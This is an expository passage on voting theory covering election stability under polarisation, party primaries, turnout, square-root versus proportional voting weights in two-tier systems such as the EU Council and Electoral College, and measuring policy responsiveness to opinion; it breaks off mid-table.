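Suppose that every opinion changes by at most *c*, some up and some down. If every opinion had risen by *c*, the outcome would have risen by exactly *c*. No opinion ends up higher than it would in that case, so by the first premise the outcome rises by at most *c*. The same argument in the other direction shows that it falls by at most *c*. The outcome therefore never moves farther than the largest change of opinion. If a small change of opinion makes the outcome of a translationally invariant election jump, the first premise must be false.

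The converse does not hold. In the park commissioner example, three members are negatively represented, but the outcome moves smoothly when their opinions change slightly.

The median satisfies both premises for every set of opinions, however polarised, so it is never unstable in this sense. Suppose 501 citizens are at −2 and 500 at 2, so the median is −2. If one citizen moves from −2 to 2, the median also moves to 2, which is no further than that citizen moved. This is a large change in one opinion, though a tiny change in the electorate as a whole. If we counted it as a small change, the median could also be unstable, even without negative representation.

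The second premise excludes any vote on a fixed proposal, because a small rise in every opinion leaves the outcome unchanged unless somebody crosses the cut-point. In the council's vote on park spending, raising a councillor's opinion never lowers spending, but B's move from 4.9 to 5.1 million makes the outcome jump from 2 to 8 million. Every swing that the Banzhaf index counts is a jump of this kind.

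The proof still works on a scale with ends, even though an opinion already at 10 million cannot rise. It only needs the outcome to shift with the opinions when they all shift by the same amount and stay on the scale. We can first lower every opinion above 10 − *c* to 10 − *c*, which cannot raise the outcome, and then raise all opinions by *c*. The rest of the argument is unchanged. The proof fails for rules tied to particular points on the scale, such as a status quo or a short list of permitted amounts.

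The theorem applies to real elections only if candidates' positions follow the electorate when everyone's opinion shifts. If two parties never change their positions, a tiny shift in opinion can change which one wins. Big swings between governments are then evidence of instability, but not of negative representation.

### Two camps and the polarisation threshold

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model becomes unstable when the electorate is polarised enough. Suppose the electorate consists of two equal camps, centred on −2 and 2, and opinions within each camp follow a normal curve with a standard deviation σ of 1. Let the width *a* of the preference curve also be 1.

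If we add up the values that all members of one camp place on each possible position, we get another bell curve. It is centred on the camp and has a width of √(σ² + *a*²), or 1.41. The electorate's total is the sum of two such curves. Two equal bell curves add up to a single peak in the middle if their centres are at most two widths apart, and to two peaks if they are farther apart. Here two widths are 2.83 and the centres are 4 apart, so there are two peaks. The general condition for two peaks is that

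*J* = (distance between the centres)² / 4(σ² + *a*²)

is greater than 1. In this case *J* = 16/8 = 2.

The peaks lie at the nonzero solutions of *y* = 2 tanh(*y*), which are about −1.92 and 1.92. The total value at the centre is 28% lower than at either peak. Candidates therefore do best close to one of the two camps, and both are equally good.

A very small change now decides between them. If the right camp spreads out so that the standard deviation of its opinions rises from 1 to 1.01, the right peak becomes slightly lower than the left one, and the outcome is about −1.92. If the left camp spreads out instead, the outcome is about 1.92. In the first case, the members on the outer side of the right camp move slightly to the right, which helps push the outcome far to the left. With the camps at −1 and 1, *J* would be 0.5 and the outcome would stay near 0 after any small change.

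The same equation describes the mean-field *Ising model*, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom tends to point the same way as the average of the others. Above a critical temperature the atoms point in random directions, but below it most of them line up, and a tiny outside influence can determine which way. Polarisation affects the election in the same way that cooling affects the magnet.

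A larger *a* lowers *J*, because citizens then still care which of two distant candidates wins. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam base their argument that higher turnout makes elections more stable on this effect. With camps at −2 and 2 and σ = 1, the election is stable if *a* is above 1.73. As *a* grows very large, the outcome approaches the average opinion, under which nobody is negatively represented.

Contact between citizens can raise or lower *J*. In Huang and colleagues' model, voters consider each other's wishes. If everyone in this example gives a weight of one half to the average opinion of the whole electorate, *J* falls from 2 to 0.8 and the election becomes stable. If they give that weight to the average opinion of their own camp instead, *J* rises to 3.2, because each camp becomes more compact while the distance between the centres stays the same.

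### Party primaries

Huang and colleagues describe a second way negative representation can arise, even if nobody abstains. If one party's voters move away from the centre, they may choose a nominee in their primary who is less able to win the general election.

Suppose there are eleven citizens. The left party's five members have opinions of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.6 and −0.3, the right party's five members have opinions of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 2, and one independent is at 0. Each party nominates a candidate at its members' median opinion, so the nominees stand at −1 and 0.8. All eleven citizens then vote for the nearer nominee. The independent is closer to 0.8, so the right wins 6–5.

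Now the right-party member at 0.8 moves to 1.3. The party's median and its nominee also move to 1.3, so the independent prefers the left's nominee at −1, and the left wins 6–5. One citizen's move of 0.5 to the right has moved the outcome 1.8 to the left. The election is also unstable, because a right-party nominee at 0.99 wins and one at 1.01 loses.

Each stage uses a median, which on its own can never produce negative representation. Combining the stages can produce it, because a party chooses its nominee without regard to the other citizens. The example assumes that primary voters ignore a nominee's chances of winning. If the right party's members cared enough about winning, they would choose a nominee closer to the centre.

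According to MIT News, primaries have become much more important in choosing American candidates since the 1970s, and primary voters tend to hold more extreme partisan views than the general electorate. Primaries could therefore have made presidential elections less stable even if turnout and the electorate's opinions had not changed.

### Party platforms from 1944 to 2012

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that American presidential elections passed from a stable to an unstable state around 1970. Their evidence is the language of the Democratic and Republican platforms, the programmes the parties publish for each presidential election. Earlier researchers had used machine learning and human judgement to count the polarising words in every platform since 1944. The counts stayed fairly steady until about 1970 and then rose sharply. The curves that Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam fitted to the data from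 1944 to 2012 have R² values of 0.86 and 0.89, so they account for nearly nine tenths of the variation.

The model predicts such a pattern. If *J* rises steadily, the best positions for candidates stay at the centre until *J* reaches 1. The distance between them then grows, at first roughly in proportion to the square root of the time since *J* reached 1.

But a high R² is weak evidence for a threshold. The period contains only 18 presidential elections. Even if polarisation had followed the predicted pattern perfectly, staying at zero until 1970 and then growing with the square root of time, a straight line through those 18 points would have an R² of 0.93. Almost any curve that ends much higher than it starts will fit such a series well. A more useful test is to compare the fits of curves with and without a threshold.

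Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, made a similar comparison for a different Ising-type model, in which voters respond to their friends and to one of two campaigns, and the transition depends on campaign spending. They used the model to predict the winners of 6,357 US House races between 1980 and 2020, and compared it with a version that has no transition and always predicts a win for the bigger spender. The full model was more accurate by a small but statistically significant margin.

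The platforms also measure what parties write, whereas instability is about how the winner's position would change if opinions were slightly different. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe this directly, and suggest inferring instability when outcomes swing much farther than opinions plausibly could. They cite the changes from Obama to Trump and from Trump to Biden. But large swings alone cannot distinguish an unstable election with responsive candidates from a close contest between two parties whose positions hardly change.

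Other models explain the growing distance between the parties without Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's threshold. Yang, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?*, assume that voters settle for any candidate who is good enough. They attribute the divergence since the 1960s to growing agreement within each party while the public stayed moderate, and find this consistent with 150 years of data from Congress. Venegeroles (2024), in *Beyond the Median Voter*, extends their model to several independent issues. When voters cluster around a single centre on one issue, parties have a reason to stay there only if each can expect votes from at least 38% of the electorate. The figure falls to 21% with two independent issues and to under 8% with three. In this account, parties diverge mainly because opinions on many issues have collapsed onto one line, and polarisation among voters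 is secondary. We cannot tell from the platform data which explanation is right.

### Do distant voters stay home?

The mechanism in Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model depends on distant citizens losing interest. The political scientist Soren Jordan, who helped to compile the platform data, raises two doubts about this in *From ferromagnets to electoral instability*, a commentary published with their paper. Voters between two polarised candidates may also feel alienated, and extreme voters may turn out because they resent the other side, however little they like their own, which is called *negative partisanship*.

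*Negative partisanship drives anti-frontrunner volatility in election dynamics* (Fontanari, 2026) models voters' resentment of the rival candidate. When that resentment is strong enough, everyone votes. The far-left citizen in the example with nine voters would then vote for the challenger at −5 as well as at −3, and the negative effect would disappear. Elections in the model are volatile even though distant voters turn out, because the polls oscillate during the campaign and the result depends on when election day falls.

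Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, model abstention mainly as indifference. Citizens about equally far from both candidates are the most likely to stay home, while extreme citizens may prefer a third party. The two main candidates then often move apart. When opinions are estimated from Twitter users on a scale from 0 to 1, the median is about 0.57, but the candidates settle at 0.2 and 0.65. The left candidate moves to 0.2 because voters on the far left might otherwise leave. The threat of leaving gives these voters influence, as D's presence does in the park example, but we can't infer from this what would happen if their opinions became more extreme.

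The evidence on who abstains is mixed. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, cite a study of Dutch municipalities in which votes were more polarised where turnout was lower. That would happen if centrists stayed home more than others, but negative representation through alienation requires the opposite. They also cite a study of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016, in which parties took more extreme positions as their electorates polarised, most strongly where turnout was low. This result fits the claim that polarisation and low turnout reinforce each other, but it concerns parties' positions, not how outcomes respond to opinions.

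Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, compared 85 countries and found a correlation of −0.22 between turnout and polarisation. Turnout therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in polarisation between countries. In their simulations, abstention by distant voters pushes two parties apart when opinions are spread fairly evenly, but has little effect when most voters are near the centre. Very high abstention brings the parties closer together again.

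### Turnout and the candidates' response

Wolf and Meir question whether the level of turnout matters. In their model, citizens vote if the difference between the candidates outweighs their personal cost of voting, and candidates move apart when turnout responds strongly to that difference. Some patterns of voting costs produce both lower turnout and less polarised candidates. If this is right, a campaign to raise turnout would make elections more stable only if it made people's decision to vote depend less on what the candidates offer. The width *a* in Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model also measures how fast interest fades with distance, and is only indirectly related to turnout. Jordan doubts the remedy too, because alienated people are difficult to get to vote and may know less about the candidates than regular voters do.

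Compulsory voting would be the clearest test, since it keeps citizens from abstaining no matter what the candidates offer. Siegenfeld mentioned Australia's compulsory voting to MIT News as one way to raise turnout. He also mentioned ranked voting, which lets people support a preferred candidate without helping the one they like least.

Wolf and Meir also find a condition similar to the threshold at *J* = 1. Suppose alienation is present, voting costs are evenly distributed and each candidate wants the largest possible lead. Two candidates at the median then have no reason to make small moves away from it if the electorate is densest at its centre, but they do if it is thinner there than on either side. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model, when *a* is close to 0, *J* is above 1 exactly when two equal camps leave such a dip in the middle. With a larger *a*, the dip must be deeper before the election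 becomes unstable.

In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model, both candidates move to the higher peak, so every electorate has an outcome except in an exact tie. But Wolf and Meir prove that in their model, with some hollow electorates, at least one candidate would want to move whatever positions the two take. The model then predicts no definite outcome, so we cannot use it to calculate anyone's opinion-sensitivity.

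Candidates' positions can also jump when voters' loyalty changes slightly and their opinions do not change at all. In *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*, Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023) study two candidates who gradually move wherever they gain votes. The right candidate moves a tenth as readily as the left one, and the electorate has two camps. A loyalty parameter sets how far a candidate can be from citizens before they stop voting. The left candidate stays on the left when this parameter is 3.78, but moves all the way over to meet the right one when it is 3.80. In their examples, the jumps occur when the electorate is polarised and the candidates differ markedly in their willingness to move. This supports the idea that polarisation and abstention together make outcomes fragile.

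A polarised electorate can also be harder to move. *Beyond persuasion* (2026) models how scandals and other shocks affect elections. In its model, the change in vote shares is proportional to the fraction of voters still willing to switch. That fraction is small in highly polarised societies, so even a serious scandal has little effect on vote shares. This is compatible with the instability that Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe, which concerns the winner's position. If two distant candidates each have close to half of the votes, a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can still move the outcome from one end of the scale to the other.

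## Voters grouped into constituencies: which measure sets the weights

Many bodies use *two-tier voting*, in which citizens vote within constituencies and the constituencies' delegates then vote in an assembly. For example, each country has one minister in the Council of the European Union, and almost every US state casts all its votes in the Electoral College for the candidate who wins the state.

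Institutions vary widely in how they allocate votes to delegates. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) compares two cases. California has 11.9% of the US population and 10.2% of the votes in the Electoral College. Under the EU's Treaty of Nice, Germany had 15.9% of the population but 8.2% of the Council's votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.9% of the votes. Votes under that treaty grew roughly with the square root of population.

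Suppose the aim is to give all citizens the same influence. A citizen changes the decision by deciding the delegate's position when the delegate also decides the assembly. In the models below these two events are independent, so

citizen's influence = chance of deciding the delegate's position × chance that the delegate decides the assembly.

Voting weights affect only a delegate's chance of determining the assembly's decision, so they must make up for any disadvantage that citizens of large constituencies have in determining their delegate's position.

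### Penrose's square-root rule

If citizens vote yes or no by coin flip, a citizen's chance of deciding the constituency's vote is inversely proportional to the square root of its population. In a constituency four times as large, that chance is half as high, so the delegate must be twice as likely to have a swing in the assembly for citizens to have equal influence. In general, the delegates' Banzhaf indices must be proportional to the square roots of the populations, which is Penrose's square-root rule of 1946. Petróczy and Csató quote Penrose's warning that voting power in proportion to population "would give the spokesmen for large nations too much power".

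The square-root rule applies to the delegates' power rather than their votes, though the two are nearly proportional when there are many delegates and none is dominant. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) discusses a proposal by Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski to give each delegate votes in proportion to the square root of the constituency's population and set the quota at an exact value calculated for that system. Grimmett thinks politicians should choose the quota, with advice from theorists. Politicians have used the rule when it suited them, as Poland's leaders did while negotiating the EU's Lisbon Treaty.

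*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) measures the "democracy deficit", the gap between the margin in the assembly and the margin among all citizens. If all citizens vote independently, giving each country votes proportional to the square root of its population also minimizes the expected gap. If votes are independent between countries but not within them, minimizing the gap requires each country's votes to be proportional to its expected margin between yes and no.

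If each voter decides by coin flip, the expected margin is about 800 votes in a country of 1 million voters and 1,600 in a country of 4 million, so the larger country should have twice the voting weight. If the yes share instead varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the expected margins are about 80,000 and 320,000, so the larger country should have four times the weight.

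When voters share swings of opinion, as they do in real elections, a citizen's chance of deciding their constituency's vote is inversely proportional to its population. For citizens to have equal influence, the delegates' Banzhaf indices must then be proportional to population.

### The linear Shapley rule

Kurz, Maaser and Napel replace yes/no votes with opinions on a line. Each delegate adopts the median opinion of the constituency, and the assembly chooses the weighted median of the delegates' opinions. If all citizens' opinions have the same distribution, each citizen in a constituency of *n* people has a 1/*n* chance of being its median. For citizens to have equal influence, a delegate who represents four times as many people must therefore be four times as likely to determine the assembly's choice.

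A delegate's chance of deciding depends on the order of the delegates along the line. In the model, a citizen's opinion has a part that the whole constituency shares and a personal part. In a large population, the personal parts almost cancel out. With a million citizens, their median has a standard deviation only about 0.00125 times that of one citizen's personal part. The order of the delegates therefore depends almost entirely on the shared parts. Since the shared parts come from the same distribution in every constituency, all orders are about equally likely, and a delegate's chance of deciding is close to the delegate's Shapley–Shubik index.

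All citizens have nearly equal influence if the delegates' Shapley–Shubik indices are proportional to their constituencies' populations. Kurz and colleagues call this the *linear Shapley rule*. William Riker and Shapley mentioned a similar rule in 1968 for delegates who use their own judgement, but they simply assumed that a delegate's index could be divided equally among the constituents.

We could also measure a citizen's influence by how much the median moves if they stay home, since even a citizen far from the median affects where it lies. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If someone left of the median in a constituency of *n* people stays home, the median moves right by 1/(2(*n* + 1)) on average. Doubling the population roughly halves this shift, so this measure leads to the same rule.

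### Why independent opinions lead back to the square root

If citizens of the same constituency form their opinions independently, the position of a delegate representing *n* citizens is the median of *n* independent opinions, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√*n*. Delegates of large constituencies are therefore usually near the centre, while delegates of small ones are more often outliers.

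If opinions are independent and one constituency is four times as large as another, its delegate's position varies half as much and is twice as likely to be in the middle of the assembly. To be four times as likely to decide, this delegate needs only twice as many votes. Kurz, Maaser and Napel prove that, as the number of constituencies grows, the ratio of two delegates' chances of deciding approaches the ratio of their votes times the ratio of the probability densities of their positions at the centre. With independent opinions, these densities are proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the number of voters in the constituency, so the votes must also be proportional to √*n* to make the chances proportional to *n*.

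The table shows what a constituency needs if it is four times as large as another and the assembly has many delegates.

| Model of the citizens | Citizen's chance of deciding the delegate's position | Delegate's chance of deciding the assembly, with equal votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, coin flips | half | equal | twice as many |
| Yes/no, shared swings within constituencies | a quarter | equal | four times as many |
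| Opinions on a line, independent | a quarter | double | twice as many |
| Opinions on a line, partly shared within constituencies | a quarter | equal | four times as many |

In large assemblies, the choice between square-root and proportional votes therefore depends on whether citizens of the same constituency tend to agree, and not on whether they vote yes or no or hold opinions on a line. But the weights must match the Banzhaf index for yes/no votes, and the Shapley–Shubik index for opinions on a line that citizens of a constituency partly share.

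Both kinds of independent citizens lead to the square root partly by coincidence. Kurz and colleagues found that the square-root rule does not hold in general when there are more than two options but not a whole interval of them.

Simulations support the rule for independent opinions on a line. Maaser and Napel, in *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, gave each constituency votes proportional to its population raised to some exponent. With 20 or more constituencies of evenly distributed sizes, the best exponent was almost always 0.5, which gives the square root. It was also the best exponent they tried for the 25 countries then in the EU and for the US states. Only Germany was visibly overrepresented.

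But the rule can fail when opinions within a constituency are even slightly correlated. If two constituencies have 1 million and 4 million people, and the shared parts of opinion have a standard deviation only 1% as large as the personal parts, the larger constituency's advantage from its central position falls from a factor of 2 to 1.006. It then needs almost four times as many votes. In simulations for the US states and the 28 countries then in the EU, a correlation of about 0.00001 between the opinions of two citizens of the same constituency was enough to require nearly proportional votes.

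### Turning a desired distribution of power into votes

Both rules specify how much power each delegate should have. Finding voting weights that produce that power is the *inverse problem* of power indices. In small assemblies, weights proportional to population can give delegates power far from what the rule specifies.

Kurz and colleagues give an example with four constituencies, which we can call North, East, South and West. They have 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population. A proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass. The table compares the Shapley–Shubik indices for three ways of allocating votes.

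| Constituency | Population | Votes equal to population | Votes of 40, 25, 25 and 10 | Votes proportional to square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 42% | 50% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| East | 25% | 16.7% | 25% | 33.3% |
| South | 24% | 16.7% | 25% | 33.3% |
| West | 9% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

If votes equal population, North can pass a proposal with any one partner, including West, because 42 + 9 = 51. East, South and West then have equal power, although East has almost three times as many people as West. With votes of 40, 25, 25 and 10, North and West together have exactly half of the votes, which is not enough, so West has half as much power as before despite having one more vote. The indices from these votes are the closest possible to the populations, because four delegates can line up in only 24 orders, so every index must be a multiple of 1/24.

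The normalised Banzhaf index gives the same percentages in all three cases. The square-root votes are about 33, 26, 25 and 15, and West's 15 votes never make a difference. Penrose's rule calls for power in proportion to the square roots, so using them directly as votes does not satisfy the rule here.

The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1968 that some target distributions of power cannot be achieved, even in large assemblies. Suppose an odd number of legislators represent groups of equal size and one more represents a smaller group, as when three legislators each represent 30% of the people and a fourth represents 10%. If the fourth has fewer votes than the others, any two of the others have a majority, and the fourth has no power. If all four have equal votes, each has 25% of the power.

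Different lists of votes can produce the same power, so even an exact target for power does not determine a single list of votes. Kaniovski and Kurz (2018), in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, note that this also makes it unclear which list to compare with the distribution of power.

With up to eight constituencies, a computer can check every possible rule. Exact methods become slow above ten constituencies, but Kurz and colleagues report that simple search methods often give excellent results. Weighting each constituency's vote by its population is a good default when there are many constituencies, none is dominant and the quota is not too high.

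The linear Shapley rule, which sets countries' votes so that their Shapley–Shubik indices are proportional to population, was tested on the populations of the 28 countries then in the EU, with quotas of 50% and 74%. It gave citizens more equal influence than votes proportional to population, whatever the differences between countries, and the improvement was greater with the 74% quota. The remaining inequality was close to zero once the shared parts of opinion had a standard deviation of about a thousandth of the range of the personal parts.

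### The Council of the European Union

The Council has replaced the Treaty of Nice weights with a rule that requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the population. Following the linear Shapley rule, Petróczy and Csató compare each country's Shapley–Shubik index with its share of the population. Germany has 17.87% of the power and 18.59% of the population, Poland 6.84% and 8.41%, Belgium 2.62% and 2.60%, and Malta 0.83% and 0.12%. Twenty countries have more power than their population share, but together they contain 25% of the EU's people.

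Whether a country's citizens are overrepresented also depends on the model. The table compares citizens' influence under three models, using the indices that Kovács and colleagues calculated from 2023 populations. For coin-flip votes, we divide the normalised Banzhaf index by the square root of population. For yes/no votes with shared national swings, we divide the same index by population. For opinions on a line with a shared national part, we divide the Shapley–Shubik index by population. We scale each column so that a German citizen's influence is 1.

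| Country | Coin-flip votes | Yes/no votes, shared national swings | Opinions on a line, shared national part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Poland | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Belgium | 0.68 | 1.81 | 1.04 |
| Ireland | 0.76 | 3.05 | 1.42 |
| Malta | 1.8 | 22 | 7 |

A Belgian has a third less influence than a German in the first column, almost twice as much in the second and about the same in the third. The second and third columns both assume that compatriots tend to agree, and both divide by population. They differ only because the second uses the Banzhaf index and the third uses the Shapley–Shubik index. Because a proposal needs far more than half of the population behind it, the third column also depends on the assumption that every country wants to move away from the status quo.

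Changing the population quota would hardly help. Petróczy and Csató find that, as long as 15 countries must agree, any population quota from 51% to 74% leaves the same countries above and below their population share. A Franco-German working group proposed requiring 60% of the countries and 60% of the population. This would shift power further towards small countries and cut the share of all possible sets of countries that could pass a proposal from 13.2% to 8.4%.

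Kovács and colleagues also examine a union of 36 countries that includes the Western Balkans, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. All 27 current members would lose power. Germany's Shapley–Shubik index would fall from 18.14% to 15.62%. Ukraine would have the fifth-highest index, 6.78%, with 7.99% of the union's population, so its citizens would be about as underrepresented as Poland's.

The two indices can rank countries and blocs differently. If Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia always voted together in the present Council, their bloc would have more power than Germany by the Banzhaf index and less by the Shapley–Shubik index. The bloc has a smaller population than Germany but counts as four countries. Kovács and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rule that a proposal needs the support of enough countries representing enough people.

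### The Electoral College

The best-known application to the United States is Banzhaf (1968), *One Man, 3.312 Votes*. For each state, a computer counted the ways the other states could cast their electoral votes that would let that state change the winner. Banzhaf then used population figures from the 1960 census to work out how often one resident could change the state's result, and combined the two. By this measure, a voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a voter in the least favoured part of the country.

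This contradicted the widespread view that the Electoral College favours small states, which get at least three electoral votes however few people live there. Sickels (1968), in *The Power Index and the Electoral College*, an early challenge to Banzhaf, describes the conventional measure as a state's electoral votes divided by its number of voters, which does give small states an advantage. But in the coin-flip model, a citizen's chance of deciding the state's result falls only with the square root of its population, while its electoral votes grow almost in proportion to population, so voters in large states have more influence.

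Miller's *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways* repeats the calculation with the 2000 census and finds that Californians have about 3.5 times the power of Montanans. California's chance of deciding the Electoral College was about 21 times Montana's, but California had about 37 times as many people, so a Californian's chance of deciding their own state's result was about a sixth of a Montanan's.

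If voters within a state share swings of opinion, a Californian's chance of deciding the state is about 1/37 of a Montanan's. If the states' own chances of deciding the election are unchanged, a Montanan then has about 1.75 times the power of a Californian. Estimates based on forecasts also gave voters in the smallest states a slight advantage.

Banzhaf defended his calculation as measuring only the inequalities that the rules create, not those that come from how citizens choose to vote. But the figure of 3.312 also depends on assuming that votes are independent, and a model with shared swings reverses the ranking.

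Bayh (1968), then a US senator from Indiana, used the calculation in *Comment* to argue for a direct popular vote. Miller finds that if each vote is a coin flip, a direct vote would give everyone except Californians more power than they have now. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's standard for county boards. It held that a county had to justify a weighted voting plan with a computer analysis of each member's power, not with practical experience of the plan.

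Miller also found an error in Banzhaf's analysis of a plan to give one electoral vote to the winner of each congressional district and two to the winner of each state. Banzhaf added a voter's chance of deciding through the district to the chance of deciding through the state, as if each person cast two independent votes. The average voter would then have more power than under a direct vote, which is impossible because a direct vote gives the highest average power of any ordinary voting rule. The error did not show because Banzhaf compared only voters in different states, and his relative figures were approximately correct.

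### Whether differences between constituencies should count

Many of these authors judge constitutions from behind a *veil of ignorance*, as if the people choosing the rules did not know which constituency they would belong to or what they would want. They disagree about how much else those people should be assumed not to know.

Maaser and Napel argue for a thick veil of ignorance. With no information about the citizens, they see no reason to assume any particular dependence between opinions. Treating opinions as independent then leads to giving each constituency votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

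Kurz and colleagues reply that if citizens were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing the boundaries to give all constituencies the same population, and unequal votes would be unnecessary. Boundaries are usually hard to change because the people within them share a history, a language or an economy, which is also a reason to expect their opinions to be related. Kurz and colleagues accept that assuming independent opinions may suit a federation whose people often move between states, such as the United States, but find it less plausible for a union of nations.

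Behind the veil of ignorance used for the linear Shapley rule, we know that the citizens of each constituency have something in common but not which way the constituency leans. All citizens' opinions have the same distribution beforehand, so the rule does not favour any country for its present politics. I think the linear rule is the better choice for the EU, because the square-root rule requires citizens of the same country to have virtually nothing in common.

 

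Kurz and colleagues suggest that the EU could use different voting weights in different policy areas, rather than one rule for all of them. For example, it could use square-root weights for competition policy, where countries may differ little, and proportional weights for agriculture and fisheries, where differences in farmland and access to the sea divide them.

Citizens with equal influence can have unequal success, and the difference in success is widest when constituencies are united. Suppose opinions within North, East, South and West are so close together that citizens of the same constituency almost always agree on a yes/no question. Each constituency is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. With 40, 25, 25 and 10 votes respectively, citizens have nearly equal influence under the linear Shapley rule. But a citizen of North gets the result they want 81% of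 the time and a citizen of West only 56%, because a citizen of North has many more neighbours who want the same thing.

Grimmett draws the same distinction between absolute and conditional influence. *Absolute* influence is the chance of a swing. *Conditional* influence is how much more likely a yes result is when a person votes yes than when they vote no, so it also reflects neighbours' tendency to vote the same way. The two are equal when votes are independent. When votes are dependent, Penrose's formula for success still holds for a citizen equally likely to vote yes or no, if it uses conditional influence.

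The citizens of these four united constituencies would have equal success only if every delegate had the same Banzhaf index, whatever the populations. Equal influence instead requires each delegate's power to be proportional to their constituency's population. With only two constituencies, one twenty times as populous as the other, a majority rule must either let the larger one decide everything or give each a veto. Kurz and colleagues consider it very debatable which of these is fairer.

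## Estimating opinion-sensitivity from policy and survey data

All the sensitivities so far come from a known rule, such as the weighted median. We have no such rule for how a country's opinions become its laws, so political scientists compare surveys with policy and estimate how far policy moves when opinion moves.

### Proximity, centrism and responsiveness

In 1963, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinions in congressional districts, taken from a 1958 survey, with the votes of the districts' representatives. Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984) list several researchers who reanalysed the 1958 data. In 1978, one of them, Christopher Achen, distinguished three quantities that are all called representation.

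- *Proximity* is the average squared distance between the constituents' opinions and their representative's position.
- *Centrism* is the squared distance between the representative's position and the constituents' average opinion.
- *Responsiveness* is the slope β in the equation position = α + β × average opinion + error. It measures how much the position differs, on average, between two constituencies whose average opinions are one unit apart.

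Proximity equals centrism plus the spread of the constituents' opinions. In the five-member body, proximity is 41/7 = 5.86 at the weighted median of 4 million and 34/7 = 4.86 at the average opinion of 5 million. The difference of 1 is the centrism of the weighted median, (4 − 5)².

Only responsiveness corresponds to opinion-sensitivity, because it concerns how the outcome changes with opinion. Proximity and centrism measure agreement, which can occur by luck.

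*“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka 2025) illustrates the difference between the two concepts with a minimum wage that starts at $11. Citizens want $10 at first and later want $11. A government that raises the wage to $12 is perfectly responsive but leaves it a dollar above what citizens want, while a government that does nothing ends up with the wage they want.

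He also compared the two on real votes. He collected 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, which showed how each legislator's district voted on the same law. Legislators sided with the majority of their district 66% of the time. For each law and chamber, he calculated this rate of agreement and the slope of the legislators' votes on their districts' support. The slope explained almost none of the variation in agreement (R² = 0.006). North Dakota's senate in 2015 had the steepest slope of all, yet only 36% of its votes matched the district majority.

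Some of this scatter is probably noise, since a state senate may have only a few dozen members. But the two quantities can differ even in perfect data, as the minimum wage example shows. Matsusaka rightly concludes that researchers should not use responsiveness as a stand-in for agreement, but this is no objection to using responsiveness to measure influence.

He supports his criticism with Achen's remark that correlations are "virtually uninterpretable within the framework of democratic theory", but a correlation is not a slope. It equals the slope times the standard deviation of opinion, divided by the standard deviation of policy. If districts become more alike, the correlation falls even if legislators respond to opinion as strongly as before, while the slope stays the same.

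### What the slope adds up

When all opinions move together, the sum of the voters' sensitivities measures how strongly the outcome responds. A regression of policy on average opinion therefore estimates this sum, if nothing else affects policy at the same time.

The voters' opinion-sensitivities sum to 1 under any translationally invariant rule, even dictatorship by a single voter. A slope of 1 therefore doesn't show how influence is distributed.

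Opinions rarely move in perfect step. If each voter's sensitivity stays constant, the slope is

β = *s*₁*k*₁ + *s*₂*k*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*k*ₙ,

where *s*ᵢ is voter *i*'s sensitivity and *k*ᵢ is how far voter *i*'s opinion typically moves when the average moves by one unit. If every member of the five-member body except B wants to spend half a million more, the weighted median stays at 4 million and the slope is 0. If B joins them, the slope is 1.

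Likewise, if one group's opinions rise together while everyone else's stay fixed, the outcome moves by the sum of that group's sensitivities.

The slope, like opinion-sensitivity itself, includes every route by which opinion affects policy, because the outcome is the position of whoever wins. Voters can influence a politician who wants to be re-elected, or they can elect someone else. In an earlier analysis of referendum votes, Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than district opinion did, and he concluded that voters get their way mainly by choosing like-minded legislators.

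### Medians in mixed districts

Gerber and Lewis (2004), in *Beyond the Median*, used individual ballot records from Los Angeles County to estimate how opinions were distributed within each district. They found that legislators follow the median voter most closely in districts where voters think alike. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam cite this pattern to support their theory of instability, in which the winner in a district with two distant camps can be far from the median voter.

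*Geography, Uncertainty, and Polarization* reports a similar pattern for about 3,000 legislators and hundreds of thousands of constituents. The gap between how Democratic and Republican legislators vote is largest in the most mixed districts.

These findings fit the instability theory, but they also fit other explanations. If everybody in a district wants nearly the same thing, the median, the average and every rule in between give nearly the same result, so a close match with the median in such a district is no evidence that the median determines the outcome. In mixed districts, two parties whose positions never responded to voters would also produce large differences between winners.

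### Two groups that usually agree

To compare the influence of two groups, researchers regress policy on both groups' opinions at once. Suppose a town has equal numbers of middle-income and high-income residents, and we observe each group's average opinion about the park for five years.

| Year | Middle-income opinion (millions) | High-income opinion (millions) | Spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
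| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

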